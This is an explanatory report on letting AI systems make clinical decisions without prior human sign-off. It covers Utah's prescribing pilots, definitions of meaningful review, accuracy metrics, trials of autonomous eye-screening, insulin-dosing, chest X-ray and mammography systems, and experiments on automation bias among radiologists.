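# Evidence from early delegations of clinical and legal decisions to AI

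## Degrees of human sign-off and how delegation is judged

Utah has authorized the company Nolla Health to test an AI system that diagnoses mild acne in adults and prescribes medicines for the skin. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. If they and the system agree in at least 95% of cases, the company may apply to send prescriptions directly to pharmacies and have physicians check them afterwards, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

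From that point, each prescription would be a delegated decision, meaning a decision about an individual that takes effect without sign-off. Sign-off here means a qualified person's approval of a specific decision before it takes effect. People may still write the system's rules, audit its records and answer complaints, but nobody reviews the patient's case and approves the prescription before the patient gets it.

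Since the 2010s, health services, insurers, benefit agencies and arbitration bodies have let machines make decisions about individuals with little or no human sign-off. The rules are still changing. In the United States, state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Utah has gone further than most states, and in October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

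The safeguard in such programs is usually called "human in the loop". The American Medical Informatics Association's (AMIA) *Proposed Policy Positions* describe the concept as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". The phrase can cover both a physician who studies every case and a manager who reads a monthly summary, so it helps to be more exact.

### Four degrees of review

Under **prior review**, a person checks each decision before it takes effect. Errors the reviewer notices never reach the patient or claimant, but the program saves skilled staff little time because someone still has to check every case.

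Under **retrospective review**, a person checks each decision after it has taken effect. In Utah's acne pilot these checks would be weekly, so a patient could use an unsuitable cream for several days before a physician saw the record. That delay may be tolerable for a cream, but it would be much less so for a drug that can do serious harm within a day.

**Sampled review** means that a person checks only a share of the decisions after they have taken effect. In the last stage of the acne pilot, physicians would audit at least 10% of cases each month, plus every case with a reported injury or a clinical disagreement. If a system makes 1,000 decisions in a month and two are seriously wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 at random will miss both about 81% of the time. A sample with no errors doesn't rule out a higher error rate either. If a system errs in 3% of cases, a random sample of 100 will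 contain no errors about 5% of the time. Sampling can estimate a program's overall performance, but it does little for the person whose case was decided wrongly.

With **escalation only**, a person sees just the cases the machine hands over because a rule requires it or someone asks. In Utah's prescribing pilots, the triggers include signs that a condition is getting worse, a mismatch in the patient's identity or records, and any safety concern. Patients can also ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. The weakness is that a mistake that sets off no trigger goes through unless the patient or a pharmacist objects. Companies also have a financial reason to escalate less, since every escalation takes physician time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements to remove that incentive.

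Most programs combine escalation with one of the other three degrees, and many plan to lighten review as results come in. A program's reputation is therefore a poor guide to what it has delegated. Utah's best-known pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, drew wide attention as autonomous medicine, but Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request in early November 2026.

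Official definitions also differ. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as fully automated when the system makes it alone, and as partially automated when the system contributes to it. Its examples of partial automation include a final decision that the system makes and an officer then reviews. If the review comes after the decision has taken effect, the decision is delegated in the sense used here, even though the guide calls it partially automated.

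A reviewer may approve every case in advance without judging any of them. **Nominal sign-off** is approval by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to judge the case, and critics have accused some health insurers of relying on it. UK data protection law tries to address this by treating a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, even if records show that a person approved it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), found evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

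### Utah's draft test of meaningful review

Utah officials have made one of the more detailed attempts to say what real review requires. In slides on a public-notice site, the state lists the lack of a line between assistive and autonomous AI among the gaps in its regulation. On November 24, 2026, the state's AI office, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session titled "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance". The office calls the text "not set in stone" and has asked for comments.

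The draft has three classes of clinical AI, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out. What separates them is how far a system can go before a clinician steps in:

- An **assistive** system supports the clinician, for example by writing up notes or proposing a diagnosis. Nothing clinical happens until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
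- A **directive** system acts first, following a written protocol with prior approval, and a provider looks at the result afterwards.
- An **integrated autonomous** system handles diagnosis, treatment or prescribing "without meaningful review".

Meaningful review, in turn, has several parts. A licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual", must do so before the output reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

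1. Checking a sample of the outputs.
2. Checking an output after it has reached the patient.
3. Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
4. Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it.
5. Giving the job to a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow a real judgment of each output.

The first two items rule out sampled and retrospective review, and the fifth is close to a definition of nominal sign-off. The fourth is easy to overlook because a veto may look much like a duty to approve. Under a veto, however, the decision goes through if the clinician doesn't respond, which happens often when the clinician is busy.

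A system's class therefore depends on more than its software. The same prescribing tool could be assistive in a clinic where a physician has ten minutes for each case, and integrated autonomous in one where the physician has ten seconds. Someone will have to decide how many outputs are too many, and that is likely to be the hardest part of the test to enforce. The class matters because directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate in Utah only inside the state's **regulatory sandbox**, a legal arrangement that suspends certain rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. Companies in the sandbox could still face malpractice claims.

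Other proposals would require much less human sign-off. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model bill for state legislatures that would license companies to run "Fully Autonomous AI", which could diagnose and prescribe "without the necessity of human supervision or intervention for each distinct case". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed that deadline, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional license on the basis of its own sworn statement. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft that a member submitted to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), would create the same kind of licensed provider and add a regulatory sandbox.

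### Fixed rules and learned models

Some systems that make decisions about people are not AI models in the current sense. A **fixed-rule system** applies conditions that people wrote, such as an income limit for eligibility. A **learned system** derives its own criteria from examples, as when a model trained on thousands of labeled photographs grades the severity of acne. The Canadian guide also distinguishes criteria developed by humans from those developed by the system, and recognizes that some systems use both. Nolla's product appears to use both, since an AI system assesses the patient while fixed rules block certain prescriptions outright.

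Fixed rules and learned models tend to fail differently. A lawyer can check a fixed rule against the statute, but an error in the rule affects everyone with the same facts, and a government can apply it to a whole population overnight. People usually can't read a learned model's criteria in this way. Its errors may cluster among kinds of people who were rare in the training data, and a new version may behave differently from the one that passed the tests.

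Several of the legal programs that are most informative about delegation used fixed rules. They are relevant to delegating decisions to learned models because they removed the same human check.

### Limits, monitoring and reversal

Besides review, a delegated decision can be controlled with a **scope limit**, a rule on which people, conditions, drugs or outcomes the machine may decide on. Nolla's system may prescribe only topical treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or hand over anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. The Utah office calls these rules "hard stops". A limit can also apply to outcomes, as in **approve-only automation**, where the machine may grant a request but only a person may refuse it.

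Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer would cause and the harder that harm would be to undo. Canada has built a similar idea into a formal scale for federal agencies. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* ranks decisions from level I, whose effects are "reversible and brief", to level IV, whose effects are "irreversible and perpetual". A system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The score that sets the level still depends partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page.

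**Monitoring** is the regular collection of data on a program's decisions while the program is running. Companies in Utah's acne and physical therapy pilots must report agreement rates, hard stops, escalations and complaints, and they have 24 hours to report a severe injury or critical failure. A report of either pauses the autonomous part of the service, and physicians must again review every case.

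That pause is one form of **reversal**, which can mean undoing a single wrong decision or switching off a whole program. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which contains the human oversight rules of the EU's AI Act, lists these separately, as the ability to override or reverse a particular output and the ability to halt the system with a stop button or a similar control.

Overturning a decision on appeal and shutting down the program that made it are not substitutes. A claimant who wins an appeal gets the money, but the rule that led to the refusal still applies to other people. An agency that shuts a program down protects future claimants, but it still has to find everyone the program has already harmed, which it can do only if it kept good records. An agency can repay a benefit with interest, but some decisions, such as one that delays a cancer diagnosis, cannot be undone.

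### Measuring whether decisions are right

For a machine that looks for a disease, two figures matter most. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. Take 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, and a machine that scores 90% on both:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
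| Machine clears | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the people the machine flags are healthy, even though it is labeled "90% accurate", because healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one. A 10% error rate among the healthy therefore produces as many flags as a 90% success rate among the ill. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were ill, the machine would flag 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so only one flag in twelve would be correct.

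Which error matters more depends on what the clinic has delegated. If every flagged person sees a doctor, the 90 false alarms take time and cause worry, but the doctor can correct them. The 10 ill people whom the machine clears go home without a clinician looking at their results. Sensitivity is therefore the first figure to check for a program that delegates the "all clear". The same reasoning applies to benefits decisions, where a wrong refusal and a wrong payment hurt different people.

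A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. In the example, a machine that declared all 1,000 people healthy would be right 90% of the time but would miss everyone who was ill. Regulators also haven't agreed on a minimum accuracy. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and answered, "we don't know".

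Many programs measure the **agreement rate** rather than accuracy. This is the share of machine decisions that a human reviewer would also have made. It is easy to collect because the reviewers are already there, and a low rate is a useful warning. A high rate shows less than it seems to, for three reasons.

Reviewers can be wrong, so a machine's rate of agreement with them is not the same as its accuracy. Suppose physicians are right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and a machine agrees with them in 95. The machine could be right in as few as 85 cases or as many as 95, depending on who was right in the five disputes. Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the company's AI and the clinicians reached the same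 top diagnosis 81% of the time and compatible treatment plans 99.2% of the time. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of cases. We can't tell from the 81% agreement rate how often the AI and the clinicians made the same mistake.

Easy cases also inflate the agreement rate. If physicians would approve 96 of every 100 requests, a program that approved all of them would agree with the physicians 96% of the time and pass a 95% threshold without evaluating any of them. Utah's acne pilot partly addresses this by also requiring the system to go through hundreds of cases without missing a hard stop.

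A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may go along with it (automation bias). Agreement then rises because the check is weaker. A better measure is evidence independent of both the reviewer and the AI, such as a biopsy, a later hospital admission or a court's finding on what the law required.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Clinical trials come closest to that standard. Researchers can compare a machine with a reference test, or randomly assign patients to a machine or a clinician and track their outcomes. But trial patients are often a selected group, and trial staff follow the protocol more carefully than staff in a busy clinic would. Experiments on reviewers address a narrower question. Researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. This is the most direct test of whether sign-off works, although no real patients are at risk in these experiments.

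Records from systems in routine use cover large numbers of ordinary people. Their main gap is that people the machine cleared often get no further test, so missed cases go uncounted. A state-supervised pilot adds published rules and regular reports on agreement, escalation and complaints, but its sample may be small, and the company under test supplies much of the data. Agency statistics measure volume and speed well but usually provide little evidence of whether the decisions were correct.

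Appeals show how often a second decision-maker disagrees with the first, but only in cases that were appealed. If 1,000 people receive refusals, 10 appeal and 8 win, this does not show that 80% of all the refusals were wrong, or that the 990 people who did not appeal had no case. Inquiries and lawsuits can uncover more than any of these sources, because judges and commissioners can compel documents and testimony and establish who knew about a fault and when. They mostly examine programs that have already gone badly wrong, so they are useful for understanding how delegation fails but a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

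## Clinical trials of systems that diagnose or dose without a clinician

Diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes, causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose some of their vision each year. Treatment works best when it starts early, so doctors recommend regular eye exams for people with diabetes. Fewer than half keep to the schedule, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

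The exam usually requires a separate appointment with a specialist. A system that gives a result in the family doctor's office could save patients that trip. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, made by the Iowa company IDx, for this purpose. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to diagnose without a clinician also interpreting the images.

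### How an autonomous eye exam works

IDx-DR is a learned system, and an exam with it has five steps:

1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye. One is centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision.
2. The clinic's computer sends the four photographs to a company server. An algorithm there checks the field of view, focus, color balance and exposure within seconds. If it rejects the photographs, the operator learns what to fix and tries again.
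3. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more.
4. If the photographs are still too poor, the system returns "insufficient quality" and gives no diagnosis.
5. If the photographs pass, separate detectors search them for typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result: the patient either has "more than mild" retinopathy or does not.

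Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, who examines the eye before anyone treats it, while those who test negative go home until the next screening. The clinic therefore delegates the all clear to the system, and the trial's investigators treated sensitivity as the measure of patient safety.

### The accuracy trial of IDx-DR

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care practices in the United States. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators were clinic staff who had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing it until the data were final.

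To determine who had the disease, the investigators gave every participant a second, much more thorough exam. A certified photographer took wide-field stereo photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the AI system's images, and a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin then graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the AI system's result. They counted disease as more than mild if it reached level 35 on a standard severity scale, or if the patient had diabetic macular edema, which is swelling in the center of the retina.

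Both the system and the readers produced a usable result for 819 people:

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| System cleared | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The sensitivity was 87% and the specificity 90%. Partway through the trial, the investigators began recruiting people with high blood sugar so that enough participants would have the disease. Correcting for this raised the specificity to 91%. The system cleared 581 people, of whom 25 (about one in 23) had the disease.

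All but one of the 25 missed patients had moderate retinopathy, for which guidelines recommend more frequent follow-up rather than immediate treatment. The system flagged everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. Swelling was harder to detect, and the system missed three of the 19 people whose retinal scans showed it at the center of the retina.

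The trial formally tested for, and ruled out, a sensitivity below 75%. The paper reports that sensitivity exceeded a preset goal of 85%, but only the estimate did. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be lower than the goal.

The system could not read the photographs of 33 people, or 3.9% of those with a completed reference grading. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease, a somewhat higher share than among the people whose photographs it could read. A clinic that treated the lack of a result as a negative result would have sent those ten home. Another 40 participants had no completed reference grading. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been about 81%.

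An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Anyone planning a screening program from that figure would have expected about 6 missed cases among the 198, but the software missed 25 in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the lower sensitivity to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by novices and a less selected group of patients.

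The trial had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether the system did better or worse than an eye doctor would have. Earlier studies measured ophthalmologists against the same severity scale and found sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved different patients and settings, but they suggest that a specialist's routine exam would also have missed some cases.

However, a specialist would have looked for more than one disease. Six people whom the system cleared had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and 13 had changes that can point to macular degeneration. The system was not built to detect either disease, so a patient who takes the AI exam instead of a full eye exam loses the chance to have such signs found.

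Developers still use the same basic design. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 test at eight US primary care sites, where the maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, tried a version with a cheaper handheld camera and one photograph per eye. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of a competing system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients without an earlier diagnosis.

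### The FDA's conditions

The FDA authorized IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one camera model, the Topcon NW400, according to the agency's summary of the decision, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces on its page *IDx-DR*. Review of Optometry's *Artificial intelligence takes on diabetic retinopathy* lists people whom clinics should not screen with the system, including those who are pregnant, those with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and those who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.

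Most of these limits match the trial's exclusion criteria. Trial patients are a selected group, so it was sensible for the FDA to let the system decide only about the kind of people on whom IDx had tested it. The 87% figure therefore doesn't apply to a clinic that screens patients with symptoms or uses another camera.

The conditions also call for a clinic to refer a patient with a positive result immediately. If there is no result, the clinic should retest or refer the patient at once, which provides for patients like the ten in the trial for whom the system could not produce a result. The clinic should strongly encourage a patient with a negative result to come back for another test, and explain that the system does not screen for glaucoma. Under the warnings, physicians should review the results and advise patients on referrals. This is a weaker check than signing off on the diagnosis,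 because physicians don't have to look at the photographs and so have little basis for disagreeing.

A general rule for this type of software came out of the same decision. The current text, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires developers to:

- test accuracy under the expected conditions of use and publish confidence intervals
- measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera
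- provide a training program and show that it works
- define in advance how large a change to the device could affect its safety or effectiveness.

Under IDx's version of the last requirement, the company must make a new submission to the FDA before it can sell software with a change of that size. The rule sets no minimum accuracy. Its special requirements also do not oblige a company to find out what happened to the patients its software cleared, so evidence on performance after authorization has to come from elsewhere.

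### Randomized trials of eye screening

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial called ACCESS. It tested whether an autonomous exam changes how many people get screened, which an accuracy trial can't show. The trial recruited 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes who had not had an eye exam in the previous six months. The AI group of 81 had an autonomous exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other 83 got a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the exam matters.

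The primary outcome was whether each participant completed an eye exam within six months. All 81 people in the AI group did, compared with 18 of 82, or 22%, in the referral group (the researchers excluded one person who had joined another eye study by mistake).

This difference is very large, but much of it probably comes from where the exam took place. One group could finish the exam before leaving the clinic, while the other had to book an appointment and travel. A clinic might get a similar increase by photographing patients' eyes on site and sending the images to a human reader. Wolf and colleagues considered comparing against that approach but chose specialist referral because it is the standard of care. The trial is strong evidence for on-site exams but weaker evidence for removing the human reader.

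The trial's result on follow-up care should be read with more caution. The system flagged 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. The paper compares this with 22% in the referral group. But the 64% covers only people who had just been told they had an eye disease, while the 22% covers everyone in the referral group, none of whom had been told this. The number of flagged patients who saw a provider was 16, compared with 18 patients in the referral group.

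The AI group's visits were better targeted, since none of the 18 referral patients had retinopathy. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI system's photographs found no missed cases, but estimated its specificity at 78.9%. By those figures, about 15 of the 25 flagged patients did not have the disease. The FDA had not cleared the system for people of this age. Retinopathy is also rarer in the young than in adults, which makes false alarms a larger share of flags.

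A randomized trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS isolated the effect of giving patients an immediate result. The AI system identified 275 patients who needed a referral. One group received the AI system's result immediately, and the other received the same advice after a delay for human grading. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 51.5% of patients with an immediate result went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports that in an American cohort, 35.5% of patients went for follow-up within three months when AI assisted the human graders, compared with 12% when it did not.

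Speed helps, but in Rwanda nearly half of the patients who got an immediate referral did not go. To protect their sight, patients who complete an exam must still see a specialist, get treatment if they need it, and keep coming back, often for years. ACCESS followed its participants for six months and measured attendance. A trial that measured vision loss would need far more people and much longer follow-up, especially among the young, few of whom have serious retinopathy.

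Autonomous screening could also free specialists for patients who need them more. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (B-PRODUCTIVE). The trial took place at an eye clinic in Bangladesh where three specialists had more patients than they could see. The researchers randomized 105 clinic days instead of individual patients. All 993 eligible patients with diabetes took the AI exam, whichever kind of day they came on. On the 51 intervention days, those with a negative result finished their visit without seeing a specialist, while on the 54 control days everyone saw one.

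The primary outcome, completed visits by patients with diabetes per specialist per hour, was 1.59 on intervention days and 1.14 on control days, an increase of 40%. The intervention figure includes 331 visits that the AI system completed alone. Without them, specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour on both kinds of day. The clinic served more people because two-thirds of the eligible patients on intervention days did not need a specialist's time, leaving room for others.

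That gain is worthwhile only if the patients who went home were healthy. Compared with human graders, the system had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%, which implies that roughly six of the 331 had retinopathy that needed a referral. The clinic scheduled 0.61 eye treatments a day on intervention days and 0.70 on control days. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with numbers this small, the trial could also have missed a real drop in treatment. The result applies best to clinics with a permanent queue. A clinic that works by appointment would gain nothing until its managers added more slots.

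Michael Abràmoff co-authored the papers on the accuracy trial, ACCESS and B-PRODUCTIVE, and all three list the system's maker among their authors' affiliations. The randomized designs and preregistered outcomes limit how much these ties could have influenced the results, but replication by groups without them would be useful.

### A voice assistant that adjusts insulin doses

The eye systems stop at a referral and leave treatment to people. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested a voice-based AI that changed patients' insulin doses. Many people with type 2 diabetes take long-acting insulin every day and need a series of small adjustments to find the right dose. Clinicians usually make these adjustments at visits three to six months apart, so patients can spend a long time on too little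 insulin.

The researchers gave patients an Amazon smart speaker with custom software. Once a day the patient reported a fasting blood sugar reading and recent insulin use, and the software replied with the dose to take. The speech interface used AI, but the dosing followed fixed rules based on published medical guidelines. A clinician chose each patient's starting dose, target range and adjustment rules beforehand, and individual dose changes then took effect without sign-off.

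The trial had 32 participants from four Stanford primary care clinics, and 16 used the assistant. The other 16 had their doses managed by their clinicians as usual, and kept an online log of their blood sugar and insulin. The main outcome was how long patients took to reach the optimal dose. The median was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days with usual care, because fewer than half of the usual-care patients had reached that dose when the trial ended at eight weeks. By then, 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care.

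The likely reason is that the assistant changed doses more often. Its patients averaged 7.3 automated adjustments in eight weeks, while patients in usual care had 1.6 in total. A nurse who phoned every few days and applied the same rules might have done as well. Because the trial compared frequent adjustment by a machine with infrequent adjustment by people, it can't separate the effects of the machine and the schedule. That distinction may not matter much to many health services, since they don't have enough nurses to make the calls.

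Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Patients with the assistant had 11 mild episodes, and the usual-care group had 10. The software reduced the dose after each episode in the assistant group. Neither group had a severe episode, but seeing none in 16 patients over eight weeks is not enough to establish safety, because that result is compatible with a true risk as high as 17%. Clinicians could also watch the data in real time, and they changed the rules or the dose for 4 of the 16 patients.

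The participants were also a selected group. The researchers screened 330 people to get 32, and required participants to speak English and be able to use the device at home without help. Patients given the assistant logged data on an average of 50 of 56 days. People less willing or able to check in every day would get fewer adjustments and so would probably benefit less.

A more sophisticated algorithm does not necessarily work better. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues of a tool for type 1 diabetes that adapts its mealtime doses to what worked for the patient before. In the trial, 33 people used the tool and an ordinary dose calculator for 12 weeks each. The adaptive tool did not improve the time they spent in the target blood sugar range, and they accepted its recommendations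 less often, 79% of the time against 94% for the ordinary calculator. Patients still decided on each dose, and comparing the tool with another machine is a harder test than comparing it with a clinic visit every few months.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend much of their time on images that turn out to be normal. If a machine could report the normal images on its own, radiologists could concentrate on the rest.

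In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) retrospectively tested an AI tool on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients in Danish hospitals. No patient was sent home based on the tool's reports. The tool flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' reports had identified only 72.3%. Because it was so sensitive, it also flagged most of the normal X-rays. It cleared 120 of 429 (28%) as normal, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study, so radiologists would still have had to read more than 90% of them. Among outpatients, who are more often healthy, the tool cleared 11.6% of all X-rays, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

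In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (January 2026), Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of this kind, including the Danish one, and concluded that the technology is ready for clinical use. The pooled sensitivity was 97.8%, but only two of the studies were prospective, and the reviewers rated five of the 11 at high risk of bias.

The reviewers' main figure for saved work, an average of 42% of X-rays cleared, is also hard to interpret. For the Danish study they entered 28%, the share of normal X-rays that the tool cleared, while for other studies they entered the share of all X-rays. A system can also clear a high share and still perform poorly. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the system cleared 99.8% but missed a third of the roughly 3,000 abnormal ones.

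The most favorable result comes from a prospective study in Russia, by some of the reviewers themselves, of 575,549 X-rays from preventive checkups. According to the review, the system cleared 54.8% of the X-rays, missed 290 abnormal ones and raised no false alarms. If there were no false alarms, the 45% it didn't clear would all have to be abnormal, but the same review gives a usual range of 1% to 20% for routine checkups. Until someone explains that discrepancy, the result is a weak basis for removing the radiologist.

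Researchers have also not agreed on what "normal" means. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note that an X-ray considered normal for an old patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a young, healthy one. According to an RSNA press release, the Danish group's later study of 1,961 patients used the broader category of "unremarkable" X-rays, which have no clinically significant findings. A broader category lets the machine clear more images, but someone has to decide which findings are clinically insignificant.

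Nash and colleagues note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A system given only the image can't recommend a scan for that patient. UK rules currently require a human to sign the final report, so autonomous reporting is illegal there. In the EU, the company Oxipit has a CE mark, the certification required for sale, for a system that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality.

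### Clearing low-risk mammograms

Breast screening has produced much larger trials. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this standard or screening with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, two read each high-risk one, and the AI marked suspicious areas.

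The primary outcome of the MASAI trial was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are a good measure of what a screening program missed. The full results, published in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). By the trial's criterion, AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial is good evidence for replacing the second reader in low-risk cases, but it did not test screening without a radiologist.

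In a prospective but non-randomized study of 31,301 women, a Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot compared standard double reading of mammograms with a strategy in which AI cleared the low-risk ones without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard double reading, and recalled 5.5% of women for further tests, compared with 4.8%.

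The strategy detected more cancers even though radiologists did less reading. Clearing a mammogram can't detect a cancer, so the increase must come from the roughly one-third of mammograms that radiologists read with AI support. Letting the AI clear the rest could only have lowered the number of cancers detected. To measure by how much, researchers would need to count the interval cancers among the women whom the AI cleared, as the MASAI team did for its participants. The detection rate rose only with standard digital mammography and remained stable with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that builds up a three-dimensional image.

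German data give some idea of how many cancers radiologists find in mammograms that AI would clear. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 exams, of which an AI system tagged 262,055 as normal. Radiologists remained responsible for all of them. They recalled 3,067 of the women whose exams were tagged normal, and 45 of those women had breast cancer. If the tags had been final, those 45 women would have been cleared, while about 3,000 women without cancer would have avoided a recall.

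## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

German radiologists found 45 breast cancers in mammograms that an AI system had tagged as normal. Human reviewers can therefore catch some machine errors, but this count doesn't show what share they catch, because it leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Experiments can measure that share because the researchers know the right answers in advance.

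Removing a reviewer exposes patients to additional errors only where the reviewer would have caught them, and it spares patients any errors the reviewer would have added. A fair evaluation therefore compares delegated decisions with review as people actually perform it, which may be much worse than review by an ideal expert.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer. Researchers first described it in aviation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) divide the bias into omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong flag.

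### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

In the best-known radiology experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

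| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was incorrect. But the table compares results for correct and incorrect suggestions, so part of each gap exists because the correct suggestions helped radiologists. The system was also simulated, and the researchers chose its 30% error rate. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

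A newer mammography study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested 10 readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A typical reader therefore found about ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less closely.

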